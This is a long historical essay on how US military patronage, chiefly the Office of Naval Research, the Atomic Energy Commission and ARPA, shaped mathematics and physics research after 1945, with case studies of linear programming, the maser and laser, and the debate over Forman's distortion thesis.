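# How military funding shaped scientific research agendas after 1945, and what it implies for AI safety research

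## How the armed services came to fund American science, 1940–1950

Military patronage of science is the long-term funding of research by armed services for their own purposes. It became routine in peacetime in the United States after the Second World War. Within a few years the services were the largest patrons of American physical science, and from the 1960s they paid for most of the early American work on artificial intelligence. Some historians argue that the money changed the research agendas of whole fields, meaning their questions, methods and standards of success. Others think it mostly funded more of what scientists already wanted to do. The disagreement is relevant today because defence and intelligence agencies, and public institutes with a security mission, now fund some of the research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm.

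The American system of military funding for science took shape between 1940 and 1950. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which Congress created in 1946, dominated it for most of the late 1940s.

### University science before and during the war

Before 1940, a professor who needed money for an experiment could ask a philanthropic foundation or draw on the university's small operating budget. The federal government paid for agricultural research and some geology but very little else on campuses, according to Arthur Laufer, an Office of Naval Research (ONR) official looking back around 1970. Earlier attempts at large-scale federal support had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted to know what they were getting, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022).

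In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed a National Defense Research Committee to President Roosevelt, who approved it. At its first meeting the committee decided to hire outside researchers under contract instead of doing the research itself, which Gross and Sampat call a radical move for its time. The scientists remained civilians and worked in universities and companies. The committee could also start projects that the military had not requested. In *New Mathematical Disciplines and Research in the Wake of World War II*, Kjeldsen (2003) connects this freedom to Bush's low opinion of research under military command. A year after approving the committee, Roosevelt placed it inside a larger body under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

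OSRD's annual budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. By the middle of 1946 it had spent more than $536 million through over 2,500 contracts. Much of the money went to a few places. Ten states received 90 per cent of the spending, and the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which worked on radar, employed more than 4,000 people at its peak. Most of the work was applied and related to the war, so the contracts changed what people studied, as they were meant to. Medical researchers, for instance, turned from peacetime problems to malaria, wounds and oxygen deprivation.

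### Bush's report and the missing foundation

Bush always meant OSRD to close when the war ended. In 1945 he sent President Truman *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report in which he proposed a permanent civilian foundation to support basic research, mainly in universities. Basic research seeks general knowledge without a particular product in view. Bush made an economic case for it as well as a military one. He called it "the pacemaker of technological progress" because practical inventions draw on general knowledge, and he warned that a country that relies on foreigners for new knowledge of this kind will fall behind in industry and trade.

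Congress took five years to create the National Science Foundation (NSF). Bush wanted scientists to run it with little political control, while Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted it to answer to the president and spread its money around the country. In 1947 Truman vetoed a bill that would have put part-time outsiders in charge. NSF was established in 1950 with $225,000 for its first year, and its budget reached the level that Bush's committee had proposed only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. By then, as NSF (2023) acknowledges in its edition of Bush's report, the Atomic Energy Commission, the National Institutes of Health and ONR had all used the delay to expand, and NSF never became the single funder of basic research that Bush had imagined.

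### How the Navy filled the gap

In April 1944 Rear Admiral Julius Furer, who coordinated the Navy's research, convened about 43 officers and scientists, who agreed that after the war the military would probably lose the interest of top scientists and the money for a vigorous programme. As a first remedy, the National Academy of Sciences, a civilian body, set up a Research Board for National Security at the services' request. But in March 1945 Roosevelt told the services not to fund the board while Congress considered its own bills, and by October it was defunct.

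The plan that survived came from a group of young reserve officers on the coordinator's staff. Their first chief had nicknamed them the "bird dogs" because he sent them out to investigate things. *The Evolution of the Office of Naval Research*, their 1961 memoir, dates their outline to November 1943. They proposed a central research office under the Secretary of the Navy, headed by an admiral, with its own money from Congress and a committee of top scientists to advise it. They had a bill ready by September 1945. Congress passed it almost unchanged, and it became law on 1 August 1946. Under the preamble, the new office was to encourage research because of its "paramount importance as related to the maintenance of future naval power".

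The office Congress created depended on professors being willing to take its money. Mina Rees, a mathematician who had helped run OSRD's mathematics panel, doubted that her colleagues would want a military service to pay for their peacetime work. She recalls in *The computing program of the Office of Naval Research, 1946-1953* that she took the job of building ONR's mathematics programme anyway, and travelled the country asking senior mathematicians what kind of programme they would accept. Captain Robert Conrad did the same for the office as a whole, touring the universities in the winter of 1945. He also worked with the Navy's lawyers on a new kind of contract, in which each university had one master agreement and the Navy could attach a "task order" whenever the two sides agreed on new work. The agreement covered basic research and left scientists free to publish it. Harvard, Chicago,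 the University of California, the California Institute of Technology and MIT accepted.

Powell (1968), in *The ONR Boston Story*, credits the chemist J. Horace Faull, chief scientist of the Boston branch of the Office of Naval Research (ONR), with persuading the remaining doubters at Harvard and MIT that this was a new sort of Navy contract. ONR's first research agenda was, to a fair extent, the wartime agenda without the urgent engineering. The Boston branch reviewed the tasks in its area that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had run during the war, and converted those with long-range promise into ONR projects. Emanuel Piore, the physicist in charge of ONR's Physical Sciences Division, wrote in *Investment in Basic Research* (November 1948) that the Navy's first support went to nuclear physicists returning from war work and to saving parts of the OSRD programme.

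The choice of contracts over grants worried some people then and has worried historians since. A contract normally buys something the agency wants, whereas a grant helps researchers do something they want. ONR used only contracts until 1959, when it added grants, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Records Overview for Researchers*. Weir (2017), in *The Navy, Science, and Professional History*, takes up the historian Ronald Doel's question of whether a scientist can really describe the beginning, middle and end of an open inquiry in a contract, and whether trying to do so would push younger scientists towards quick results. His answer draws on interviews with two ONR officials who funded geophysics. They remembered having no rules and writing them as they went along. They gave money to laboratory directors they knew and trusted, many of them from the war. If their memory is right,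 the legal form did little to confine research in those years, but that freedom depended on personal trust and would last only as long as the same people remained in place.

### From a professor's idea to a published paper

Usually, a professor wrote to ONR with an idea that nobody in the Navy had requested. ONR accepted such proposals in place of the competitive bidding that governed other military purchases. The proposal went to the head of the relevant branch, a civilian with research experience. ONR used the title "scientific officer" for the officials who chose and followed projects, and other agencies later called them programme managers.

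Piore lists what the branch heads considered:

- the scientific merit of the work
- the ability of the investigators
- the training it would give young scientists
- the university's experience in the subject and the backing of its administration
- the possible effect on the Navy's present and future needs

Outside advisers helped with the first four, and who they were depended on the field. Committees of the National Research Council, a civilian body, reviewed proposals in pure mathematics, astronomy and the earth sciences. In chemistry and nuclear physics, ONR appointed its own committees with members from outside the Navy. In electronics, where the Navy had its own expertise, proposals went to scientists in the naval bureaus and laboratories, who worked on naval equipment every day. Favourable recommendations then went to an executive committee and on to the Chief of Naval Research, who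 approved the contract.

A project at Princeton in 1948 shows how loosely this could work. George Dantzig, a mathematician with the Air Force, had been trying to calculate what the service called programs: schedules of training, supply, maintenance and combat that required no more aircraft or crews than it had. He had reduced the task to a linear programme. In the notation that later became standard, this means choosing non-negative quantities x to make a total c·x as large as possible within the limits Ax ≤ b. Each row of A records how much of one resource each activity uses, and the matching entry of b records how much of that resource is available.

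Dantzig came to Princeton in the spring of 1948 to ask the mathematician John von Neumann where a university project on linear programming might go. While there, he met Albert Tucker, a Princeton topologist, by chance. Tucker tells the story in an interview in Princeton University's *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s* (1985). Dantzig gave him a five-minute introduction to the subject, Tucker remarked that the problem seemed to have connections with the topology of networks, and that "rash remark" led to a project with Tucker as its director. Dantzig had arranged for Air Force money, but the Air Force had no research office at the time. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) already had a contract at Princeton with Tucker's colleague Solomon Lefschetz. Attaching Tucker's work to that contract as a sub-project was the quickest option, and work began that summer.

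Tucker hired two graduate students, David Gale and Harold Kuhn, and by the end of the summer they had worked out a result that von Neumann had foreseen. Every linear programme has a partner, called its dual. The dual problem is to choose nonnegative prices y for the resources that minimise the total b·y while keeping Aᵀy ≥ c, so that the resources each activity uses cost at least what the activity earns. The total earnings c·x can never exceed b·y, since c·x ≤ y·Ax ≤ y·b. The duality theorem adds that if either problem has a best solution, so does the other, and the two totals are equal. The same mathematics applies to a two-person game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because the players' searches for their best guaranteed average payoffs are linear programmes dual to each other.

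The three presented the paper at a conference in Chicago in 1949. Kuhn and Tucker then asked what happens when the total or the limits are curved, and their *Nonlinear Programming* of 1950 gave conditions that any best solution must meet. Kjeldsen points out that this second step came from mathematicians' wish to generalise a theorem, not from a military application. ONR kept renewing its support until 1972. Much of the group's work on games appeared in *Annals of Mathematics Studies*, an ordinary academic series that Tucker had helped to start. About half the papers in each of its volumes on game theory came from ONR contracts, and the other half from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had begun as an Air Force project.

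The Navy formally asked for little in return for its funding. Laufer says the main product of a contract was a report "or preferably a paper in a scientific journal", with minimal supervision. Tucker's account of the Princeton project describes a chance meeting and a convenient contract. Rees's account, which Kjeldsen quotes, adds that her staff had noticed that Dantzig's results might cut the cost of Navy logistics. They told the Deputy Chief of Naval Operations for Logistics, who summoned every senior officer with an interest in the subject to a presentation, and ONR set up a separate Logistics Branch with its own research programme. Both accounts can be true, because the Navy left it to its own staff to find uses for the research, and a professor could work for years without having to consider them.

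### Whether the research was basic

ONR described most of the work it funded as basic research, a term that both critics and defenders of the office have relied on, but definitions of it varied. *Research and Development*, a chapter in Furer's history of the wartime Navy Department, reserved the term for the work of people who follow their own curiosity on subjects they choose. The Defense Department defined it by the investigator's aim, which had to be fuller knowledge rather than an application. Under that definition, a project can be basic research even if its sponsor has a practical use in mind. Laufer gives the example of a biologist who received Navy money to study the sweat glands of Aboriginal Australians. When a senator objected, the Navy replied that these people perspired very little, and that learning why might help crews in confined undersea spaces, where water vapour is a nuisance.

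Piore wrote openly that ONR supported basic research for a practical reason, to secure a broad base for applied research and development. In applied research, scientists look for the new knowledge that a particular use requires, and in development, engineers use known principles to build a working device. Calling a project basic therefore describes how the scientist approached the question but doesn't explain why the Navy picked that question over another.

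### Money and numbers

By late 1948 Piore's division alone supported about 500 projects at around $20 million a year, involving about 1,800 senior scientists and 2,000 graduate students. Half of the projects received less than $15,000 a year. Nuclear physics, with its large machines and teams, was the exception, and it took 30 per cent of the division's money in fiscal year 1947–48. The rest of physics took 15 per cent, mechanics and materials 12, electronics 11, geophysics 9, mathematics and chemistry 8 each, and fluid mechanics 7. Laufer counted 1,200 contracts at 200 institutions across all of ONR's divisions by 1949, with 3,000 scientists and 2,500 graduate students working on them.

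NSF's first appropriation was about one ninetieth of what Piore's division at ONR spent in a year. Even so, ONR received about three times as many worthwhile proposals as it could support. The Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, set up in the 1950s to support university research, modeled their policies on ONR's, as did NSF. Alan Waterman, ONR's first chief scientist, became NSF's first director.

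### Accident or design

In the best-known account, *Science and the Navy* (1990), Sapolsky calls the Office of Naval Research (ONR) a "surrogate national science foundation" for the years 1946 to 1950 and argues that it took on this role largely through bureaucratic accident rather than any particularly enlightened policy. Part of the background was a dispute over nuclear propulsion. Vice Admiral Harold Bowen, ONR's first chief, wanted the office to develop it for ships, but he lost that job to the Navy's Bureau of Ships. According to Wang (2001), in *The History of Science in the United States*, the bird dogs' idea of cooperation with university scientists then came to dominate the office.

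The bird dogs' own account describes a much more deliberate effort. They had written basic research into their organisation chart by September 1944, well before Bowen took over, and they describe years of memos, evening meetings and lobbying. At one point they were ready to risk their commissions by going over their superiors' heads to Roosevelt, who died before they could see him. Piore also describes the Navy as acting deliberately. In his account, it wanted to replace the one to two generations of graduate students lost to the wartime draft and to keep the friendships it had made with scientists.

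Participants tend to remember themselves as far-sighted, and this memoir appeared fifteen years after the victory it celebrates. Yet it agrees with Sapolsky on the most important point. It says the law's effect went far beyond the participants' expectations, because the Navy turned out to be the only agency with the power to step in when OSRD closed. Their 1944 plan had assumed that Congress would create an outside agency and that the Navy's office would work alongside it, so they had not planned for the office's national role. Weir, a historian of the Navy, values the three chapters on ONR's origins in Sapolsky's book, but complains that the book shrank to six short chapters and never looked deeply into how ONR worked.

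As Laufer remarks, the civilian OSRD had paid mostly for applied and secret war research, yet the military ONR paid mostly for basic and open research. Some historians, whose view Wang summarises, argue that support with "no strings attached" was part of a military plan to draw scientists towards practical work. Others reply that a turn towards practical topics can be healthy for a discipline, and that many scientists were glad to help in the Cold War. ONR's origins don't settle the disagreement. Even if nobody planned ONR as a national patron, it could still change what the country studied by choosing which proposals to fund, and it accepted one in three.

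### How a patron shapes an agenda, and why it is hard to prove

A patron can influence a field through the questions it funds, how it has researchers organise their work, the students it trains and the results it lets researchers publish. The early years of the Office of Naval Research (ONR) offer some evidence on each, but every piece of that evidence looks weaker when one considers what would have happened without ONR.

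The breakdown of the Office of Naval Research's (ONR) spending on mathematics overstates how far it pushed the field toward applications. Four fifths of the money went to applied mathematics and computing devices, but computers cost far more than theoretical work, and more than a third of the contracts had theoretical aims. Before the war, very few mathematicians at American universities had cared about applications, and their colleagues did not think much of those who did. The war had already drawn many mathematicians into applied work before ONR existed.

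It is also hard to tell whether military funding changed how physicists organised their work. Nuclear physics under ONR relied on big machines and big teams, but physicists had started building large accelerators with foundation money in the 1930s and would surely have wanted larger ones from any patron who could afford them.

A patron's influence may last longest through training, because students can keep working on a subject after the contract ends. ONR paid graduate students as research assistants, which was new, and considered training when choosing projects. At Princeton, Gale wrote his dissertation on linear programming and games, and Tucker's other students in those years included John Nash and Lloyd Shapley. It is hard to say what they would have studied if Tucker had gone back to topology.

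The record looks best on publication. Piore counted only three classified projects among the 500 at universities, and he thought that secrecy in basic research came from ignorance and fear. Practically all universities also banned secret work from campus after the war, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). But Piore's count covers only work that stayed on campus. When part of a project needed classification, ONR discussed with the researcher and the university whether to move that part to a commercial or naval laboratory.

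In each of these cases, whether the Navy changed the agenda depends on what the field would have studied under a different patron or with less money. Nobody can observe that, and the answer depends heavily on which alternative one considers. If the alternative is a much smaller budget, ONR's effect on science was plainly enormous. Weir reports that Columbus Iselin, who directed the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, said that without ONR's money its scientists would hardly have got beyond the local bay, and would have gone there in their smallest vessel. If the alternative is an NSF that opened in 1946 with the same money, the effect might be modest in pure mathematics, where mathematicians judged the proposals, and larger in electronics, where naval scientists did.

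Historians have to rely on substitutes, such as following a field before and after military money arrives, or comparing it with a field or country where someone else paid. ONR's rejected proposals would also make a good comparison, since Piore considered many of them worthwhile and turned them down only for lack of funds.

Tucker was a topologist before the Princeton project, and afterward he worked mainly on linear programming for the rest of his career, with ONR funding. But he said that he was having trouble getting back into topology after the war and was open to something new, and the Air Force was ready to pay if ONR did not. Without either service, he might never have heard of the problem, which came out of Air Force planning. The subject itself did not need the American military. Leonid Kantorovich had worked out much of it in Leningrad in 1939, starting from a production problem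 at a plywood trust, though hardly anyone took notice for years. At Princeton, military money probably supplied speed, a group of gifted students and an audience.

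## Physics under military funding, 1945–1969

Much of the historians' debate about military patronage concerns physics, and most of that debate goes back to a 1987 article by Paul Forman, a historian at the Smithsonian Institution. In "Behind Quantum Electronics", which covers American physics between 1940 and 1960, Forman claimed that military funding had turned the field from fundamental questions towards devices and techniques. Historians call this the distortion thesis, and a writer in Berfrois says they "continue to trade barbs" over it.

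### Forman's evidence

Forman collected figures on membership of the American Physical Society, papers at its meetings and, above all, funding. Kaiser (2020), a physicist and historian at MIT, goes through them in a lecture. Spending on basic physics research grew by a factor of 25 in about fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. Defence agencies provided 96 per cent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, even though the civilian National Science Foundation had opened in between.

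Both percentages count the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a defence agency. This is reasonable because the AEC, though nominally civilian, was responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. But it also paid for nearly all of the big particle accelerators, which physicists used to look for new elementary particles, a subject far removed from weapons. A physicist whose salary falls within the 98 per cent might have been improving radar or searching for mesons, so the percentages don't show how much of the research had a military purpose.

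The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) funded physics generously because it wanted a supply of physicists, which it could get without caring much what they studied. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser 2020) quotes a July 1951 memo in which AEC staff worked out how many accelerators to build. They reasoned that if N nuclear physicists were "willing, able, and eager" to use them, and five made an effective team, the commission should build N/5, or two a year for as long as the international situation stayed roughly the same. Three years earlier, its scientific advisers had said that one new accelerator in the range of a billion electron volts was enough for the science, but the commission built two to protect physicists' morale. By 1953, three quarters of the physicists who had finished their doctorates with AEC support were taking jobs with the AEC.

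Besides funding, Forman cited examples of research, chiefly quantum electronics, in which physicists use the energy levels of atoms and molecules to generate and control radiation. He traced the field to wartime radar and to what the military wanted after the war. He concluded that physicists had kept an illusion of autonomy while losing control of their discipline's direction. Kaiser quotes him as saying that they "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had".

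Some physicists of the time openly acknowledged the connection. In *Physics, physicists, and security*, published in *Physics Today*, Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote that for fifteen years much of American physics research, and a high proportion of physicists' working hours, had been related to national security. This suggests that the profession knew who was funding it. Physicists could still have misjudged how the money affected the questions they studied, which was Forman's charge.

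### Replies and extensions

Stuart Leslie supported Forman's view with a study of MIT and Stanford in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993). He argued that defence contracts there had shaped which problems engineers and physicists thought important, what they taught and where their students went to work. MIT's budget followed defence funding. In Kaiser's figures, it dipped when the wartime radar laboratory closed and then climbed steeply for most of two decades. MIT and Stanford were among the universities that took the most military money, so Leslie's book is better evidence of what such money could do when concentrated than of what happened in an average physics department.

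In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles draws a different conclusion from much the same facts. By the late 1940s the federal government was spending about a billion dollars a year on research and development, mainly through the Defense Department and the AEC, and the Korean War pushed spending permanently higher. Kevles accepts that physics became part of the national security system "across a broad front", but he thinks it flourished there. High-energy particle physics grew, as did branches with direct military uses, such as microelectronics. He calls the result a diversification.

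Historians usually read the 1990 journal version of Kevles's essay as a reply to Forman. Calling physics distorted assumes that there is an undistorted physics to compare it with, and Kevles doubted that anyone could say what that was. In his view, physics is whatever physicists do at the time. Both men agree that physicists depended on the military, but they disagree about whether the growth of new branches displaced other work.

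Leslie wrote that nothing before the war had fully prepared scientists for the scale of the wartime mobilisation. Some historians of the 1920s and 1930s object that this exaggerates the break, because physicists had already developed techniques, and ties with industry and government, that prepared them for the Cold War. One such technique was microwave spectroscopy, the study of molecules through the short radio waves they absorb. In 1934 Claud Cleeton and Neal Williams at the University of Michigan built tiny vacuum tubes that produced waves about a centimetre long, and measured how ammonia gas absorbed them. The first maser, twenty years later, used the same property of ammonia. So at least some of the physics that Forman attributed to military patronage had begun without it. But hardly anyone followed up the Michigan experiment before the war, and by 1950 several laboratories were working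 on microwave spectroscopy.

The war itself is a third possible cause, distinct from prewar developments and peacetime military funding. Peter Galison writes in *Physics between War and Peace* that "no aspect of science funding remained unchanged" by it. Physicists came out of the war with new skills, new contacts and a lot of surplus equipment. They would have had these even if the Navy had then stopped funding universities.

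### Charles Townes and the maser

Both sides have used Charles Townes's career as their standard example. Townes earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1939, joined AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories, and spent the war designing radar for bombers.

The armed services kept asking for radar with shorter wavelengths. An antenna of width D spreads its beam over an angle of roughly λ/D, where λ is the wavelength, so halving the wavelength gives a picture twice as sharp, or an equally sharp one from an antenna half the size. Towards the end of the war they went down to 1.25 centimetres, but water vapour in the air absorbs waves of about that length, and the new radar's range was so poor that the military considered it a failure. Townes saw that such strong absorption made microwaves a good way to study molecules, and after the war he used surplus radar parts to do so,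 first at Bell and from 1948 at Columbia University. This seems to fit Kevles's account, since Townes used military equipment for a purpose of his own, though Forman could fairly answer that he got the idea from the equipment.

Townes worked in Columbia's Radiation Laboratory, which the three military services funded jointly. In 1950 the Navy asked him to chair a committee on ways to generate millimetre waves. Existing tubes needed a metal cavity about the size of the wavelength, and nobody could machine a millimetre-sized cavity precisely enough. The Navy hoped for more compact radar and new communication channels. Townes wanted a source of short waves because many molecules absorb them more strongly than longer waves. These interests coincided so closely that it is impossible to say whose agenda the committee was following.

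On the morning of a committee meeting in Washington in April 1951, Townes sat on a park bench and thought of using molecules as the source. Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* explains that the physical basis was Einstein's 1917 work on the quantum theory of light. An excited molecule can give up its energy at random (spontaneous emission), or a passing wave of the right frequency can stimulate it to emit radiation in step with the wave. But the same wave is just as likely to lose energy to a molecule in the lower state. If N₂ molecules are in the upper state and N₁ in the lower, the wave grows in proportion to N₂ − N₁ (when the two states have equal weight). In any gas at an ordinary steady temperature, N₁ is larger, so the wave dies away.

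Townes proposed passing a beam of ammonia through an electric field that would steer excited molecules into a cavity and deflect the rest, so that excited molecules in the cavity would outnumber those in the lower energy state. He built the device with James Gordon, a graduate student, and Herbert Zeiger, a postdoctoral researcher, and it first ran in the spring of 1954. They called it a maser, for microwave amplification by stimulated emission of radiation. It worked at 1.25 centimetres, the wavelength of the disappointing radar, rather than at the millimetre wavelengths the Navy wanted.

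The Army Signal Corps, ONR and the Air Force paid for the maser project, though Zeiger lived on a fellowship from a chemical company. None of these sponsors tried to stop the project during the long period when it produced nothing, but two physicists did, both of them Nobel laureates by the time the maser was famous. Townes recalled in his memoirs that Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, the department's former and current chairmen, came to his office and told him to give up because it would not work and he was wasting money, but he had tenure and carried on.

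The maser does not fit a simple form of the distortion thesis, in which a sponsor pulls reluctant physicists towards devices, because Townes was not reluctant. But its history could also support Forman's argument. Two of the best physicists in the country thought the project was a poor use of funds, and they might well have ended it if the department had been paying for it out of a small budget of its own. Abundant military money probably kept the project going. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the same idea in Moscow at nearly the same time, so the invention did not depend on the American services. However, the Soviet state had its own interest in radar, so their work is weak evidence of what would have happened under a civilian patron.

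### From the maser to the laser

Early in 1957, according to Bromberg (1988), in *The Birth of the Laser*, an official of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research approached Townes and other senior physicists at the Radiation Laboratory. He suggested that they extend the maser to shorter waves, in the millimetre and infrared ranges. Most people in the field expected this to get harder and harder. In Einstein's theory the ratio of the coefficients for spontaneous and stimulated emission is

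A/B = 8πhν³/c³,

where ν is the frequency, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. The ratio grows with the cube of the frequency. At high frequencies, excited molecules therefore lose their energy at random much faster, and it seemed that keeping enough of them excited would take an impractical amount of power.

Townes did not work through the problem until the end of that summer, when he found that visible light needed no more excited atoms than infrared did. Visible light would probably be easier, since experimenters already had good techniques for handling it, so he decided to skip the range the Air Force had asked about. The cavity would have to be thousands of times longer than the wave, so many patterns of vibration could compete inside it. His brother-in-law Arthur Schawlow, who worked at Bell, solved this by keeping only two small mirrors facing each other and leaving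 the sides open. Waves travelling along the axis bounce back and forth and grow, while the others escape. Their paper appeared in December 1958, after AT&T had applied for a patent.

In this case the sponsor raised the question first, and Townes changed it. The Air Force was not the only influence, since Townes was also a paid consultant to Bell, which expected to own the result. In July 1958 he applied to the Air Force for money to build a potassium-vapour laser at Columbia. His application mentioned precise spectroscopy and the measurement of length, and the Air Force funded it quickly. The application does not show that he adapted his plans to suit the military.

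Gordon Gould's case was quite different. Gould, a graduate student at Columbia, had written down his own design in November 1957 and coined the word "laser". He imagined that the focused beam could heat a small target enough to start nuclear fusion. He took the idea to TRG, a small company funded mainly by military contracts, and TRG took it to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon had founded in 1958 after Sputnik. ARPA was looking for ways to shoot down missiles and had more money than it could easily spend. TRG asked for $300,000, and ARPA awarded it $999,000 for a secret programme. The government then refused Gould a security clearance, so he could not participate fully in the project he had designed. He could present only some unclassified calculations at a conference in June 1959. This step supports Forman's view of who controlled the research more than any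 other in the laser's development.

Theodore Maiman built the first laser in the spring of 1960 at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, using company funds and despite his immediate supervisor's doubts. By December there were five kinds of laser, none of them from Columbia or TRG, the two groups whose military contracts Bromberg describes. Military money still contributed to Maiman's work. Hughes sold mostly to the armed services. Maiman had just designed a compact ruby maser for the Signal Corps, and his first laser used a ruby left over from maser experiments. He favoured solids partly because they would make smaller and more rugged devices, which a military engineer would also want. In September 1959 he had also attended a quantum electronics conference that Townes had organised at ONR's request, where he learned that the other groups were in trouble.

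At Bell, Ali Javan preferred gases because their simplicity made them better for studying physical processes. He and William Bennett spent more than a year measuring how excited helium atoms pass their energy to neon before trying to build a working laser. IBM's entry came from a new laboratory under Emanuel Piore, who had moved there from ONR and offered physicists much the same freedom. Bromberg attributes the freedom in these companies to a shortage of scientists, which let them insist on it. She also notes that officials at ONR and the Air Force research office often felt loyal to their disciplines as well as to the services. She thinks the laser received support partly because it "had something in it for everyone", and also because of the close ties between universities, companies and the services, and the money and prestige that science enjoyed after Sputnik.

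### Laser weapons and new physics

After 1960, ARPA wanted to know whether a laser could destroy a ballistic missile. *Light and Shadow* (2018), the abstract of a public lecture at the American Institute of Physics, describes how a small group of consultants took up the question at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon. The group included Townes and Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard. They needed to understand how very intense light affects the matter it passes through.

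In ordinary light, the electric charges in a material shift in proportion to the wave's electric field E. In intense light, the resulting polarisation P has further terms, P = ε₀(χ₁E + χ₂E² + χ₃E³ + …), where ε₀ is a constant and each χ is a property of the material. If E varies as cos ωt, then E² varies as ½(1 + cos 2ωt), so some of the light comes out at twice the frequency and therefore a different colour. Work on such effects, known as nonlinear optics, later won Bloembergen a Nobel Prize.

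Martin and Janssen, in *Beyond the Crystal Maze*, summarise a study of this group by the historian Benjamin Wilson. In his account, the consultants moved between their universities and secret committees, and produced knowledge that was both basic and militarily relevant. By the late 1960s their research had ended any hope of using the lasers of the day against missiles. ARPA had influenced the agenda because it had a particular reason to care about high intensities, but physicists outside the committees would soon have found many of the same effects just by working with lasers. For example, researchers at Michigan doubled the frequency of laser light in 1961, a year after Maiman's success.

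Bromberg returned to Forman's field in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006). She read the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics and found that those who worked on military devices were studying fundamental topics at the same time. Her main case is Marlan Scully, whose applied work and studies of the foundations of quantum theory contributed to each other. Scully later became known for proposing the "quantum eraser", an experiment in which erasing the record of a particle's path brings back an interference pattern.

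This is good evidence that a physicist could work on devices without abandoning deep questions, but weaker evidence about the whole field. Scully was unusually successful, and successful scientists can choose their topics more freely than a new graduate on a contract. Forman's thesis could still be true of the hundreds of physicists who never published on foundations, and a study of the exceptions would not reveal it.

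### The rise and collapse of the physics PhD

Kaiser objects to Forman's argument for a different reason. He calls it "dollar determinism" because it goes directly from the Pentagon's money to physicists' ideas and leaves out the institutions where people learn physics. In his own research, he studies how many students there were and what they learned.

After 1945, the number of physics doctorates in the United States grew about twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined. It levelled off in the 1950s, rose rapidly again after Sputnik, peaked around 1970 and then fell more steeply than in any other field. The size of the generation does not explain these changes, because the share of Americans aged 25 to 29, the usual age for doctoral study, was falling during the boom and rising during the collapse.

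Kaiser attributes the boom largely to policy, which was based on a misleading statistic. In the mid-1950s two Soviet émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, studied Soviet technical education with secret support from the Central Intelligence Agency. Both warned against simple comparisons, because many Soviet students took correspondence courses and many engineers became administrators. Politicians and journalists ignored the warnings and repeated a ratio from DeWitt's tables, which showed the Soviet Union producing two to three times as many graduates a year in engineering and applied science as the United States. DeWitt's category included agriculture and health but left out physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. When Kaiser removed the first two fields and added the other four, the Soviet lead shrank by a factor of ten, to nearly nothing.

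Leading physicists helped spread the number. Hans Bethe of Cornell used it in radio talks after Sputnik, although he had pencilled questions about its source in the margin of his script. Rabi, who advised President Eisenhower, urged him to use Sputnik as a pretext for closing the gap, though notes of the meeting suggest that Rabi did not believe in the gap himself. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act within a year. It provided about $1 billion and paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships in its first four years, all in fields Congress considered useful for defence. These physicists seem to have kept control of their discipline, since they wanted more students and used national security as an argument because it worked.

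In 1963 the job registry of the American Institute of Physics listed 449 students looking for work and 514 jobs. In 1968 it listed 989 students and 253 jobs, and in 1971 it listed 1,053 students and 53 jobs, or about twenty applicants for each. By then the government had ended draft deferments for most graduate students, deficits had squeezed federal budgets, and both campus protesters and Pentagon auditors were asking why the military paid for basic physics. Kaiser compares this boom and bust to a speculative bubble. Each rise had encouraged more investment, and physics departments had expanded as if the growth would last.

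The boom also narrowed the range of people who became physicists. Women earned about 16 per cent of physics bachelor's degrees in the 1930s and 4 per cent in the 1950s, and their share of doctorates fell from 4 per cent to 2. The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, must explain part of this, since nearly all veterans were men.

### How large classes changed quantum theory

In *Quantum Legacies*, Kaiser (2020) connects these numbers to the content of physics. Quantum theory describes a particle by a wave function, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each measurement result. Physicists still disagree about what the wave function represents and why a measurement produces one definite result. American students in the 1930s had to think about these questions. J. Robert Oppenheimer devoted nearly a fifth of his Berkeley lecture notes to them, and examiners at the California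 Institute of Technology asked candidates to discuss the nature of observation.

By the 1950s these questions had nearly disappeared from American classrooms. In a notebook that Caltech students shared about their oral examinations, one complained in 1953 that his work on "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been useless. Freeman Dyson told his class at Cornell that he would not follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy".

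Forman's thesis offers a ready explanation, since a military sponsor has little use for debates about what the wave function means. Other historians have pointed to the war, when physicists had to produce numbers quickly, a habit they may have kept. Kaiser tested both ideas, along with a third, that industrial employers wanted graduates who could calculate. The clearest counterexample to the first two is Lothar Nordheim, who directed the physics division at the wartime Oak Ridge laboratory and began working full-time on the hydrogen bomb in the autumn of 1950. That spring he had taught quantum mechanics to a dozen students at Duke University, beginning with the theory's implications for causality and spending two further lectures on a single puzzling experiment. As for employers, Kaiser found no correlation between the style of a department's course and where its students found jobs.

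Class size did correlate with style. Kaiser collected lecture notes from graduate courses of the 1950s and worked out how many students had attended each:

| Style of course | Average class size | Share of notes on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | 12.7 | 12.8% |
| Pragmatic | 39.3 | 2.6% |

Classes three times as large gave about a fifth as much attention to interpretation, probably because a teacher with a hundred students can mark calculations but not essays, and students have little reason to prepare for essay questions they will never face. Publishers and authors adapted too. Kaiser and his assistants examined 6,261 problems in 33 graduate textbooks from the three decades after 1949 and found that only about one in ten required an answer in words.

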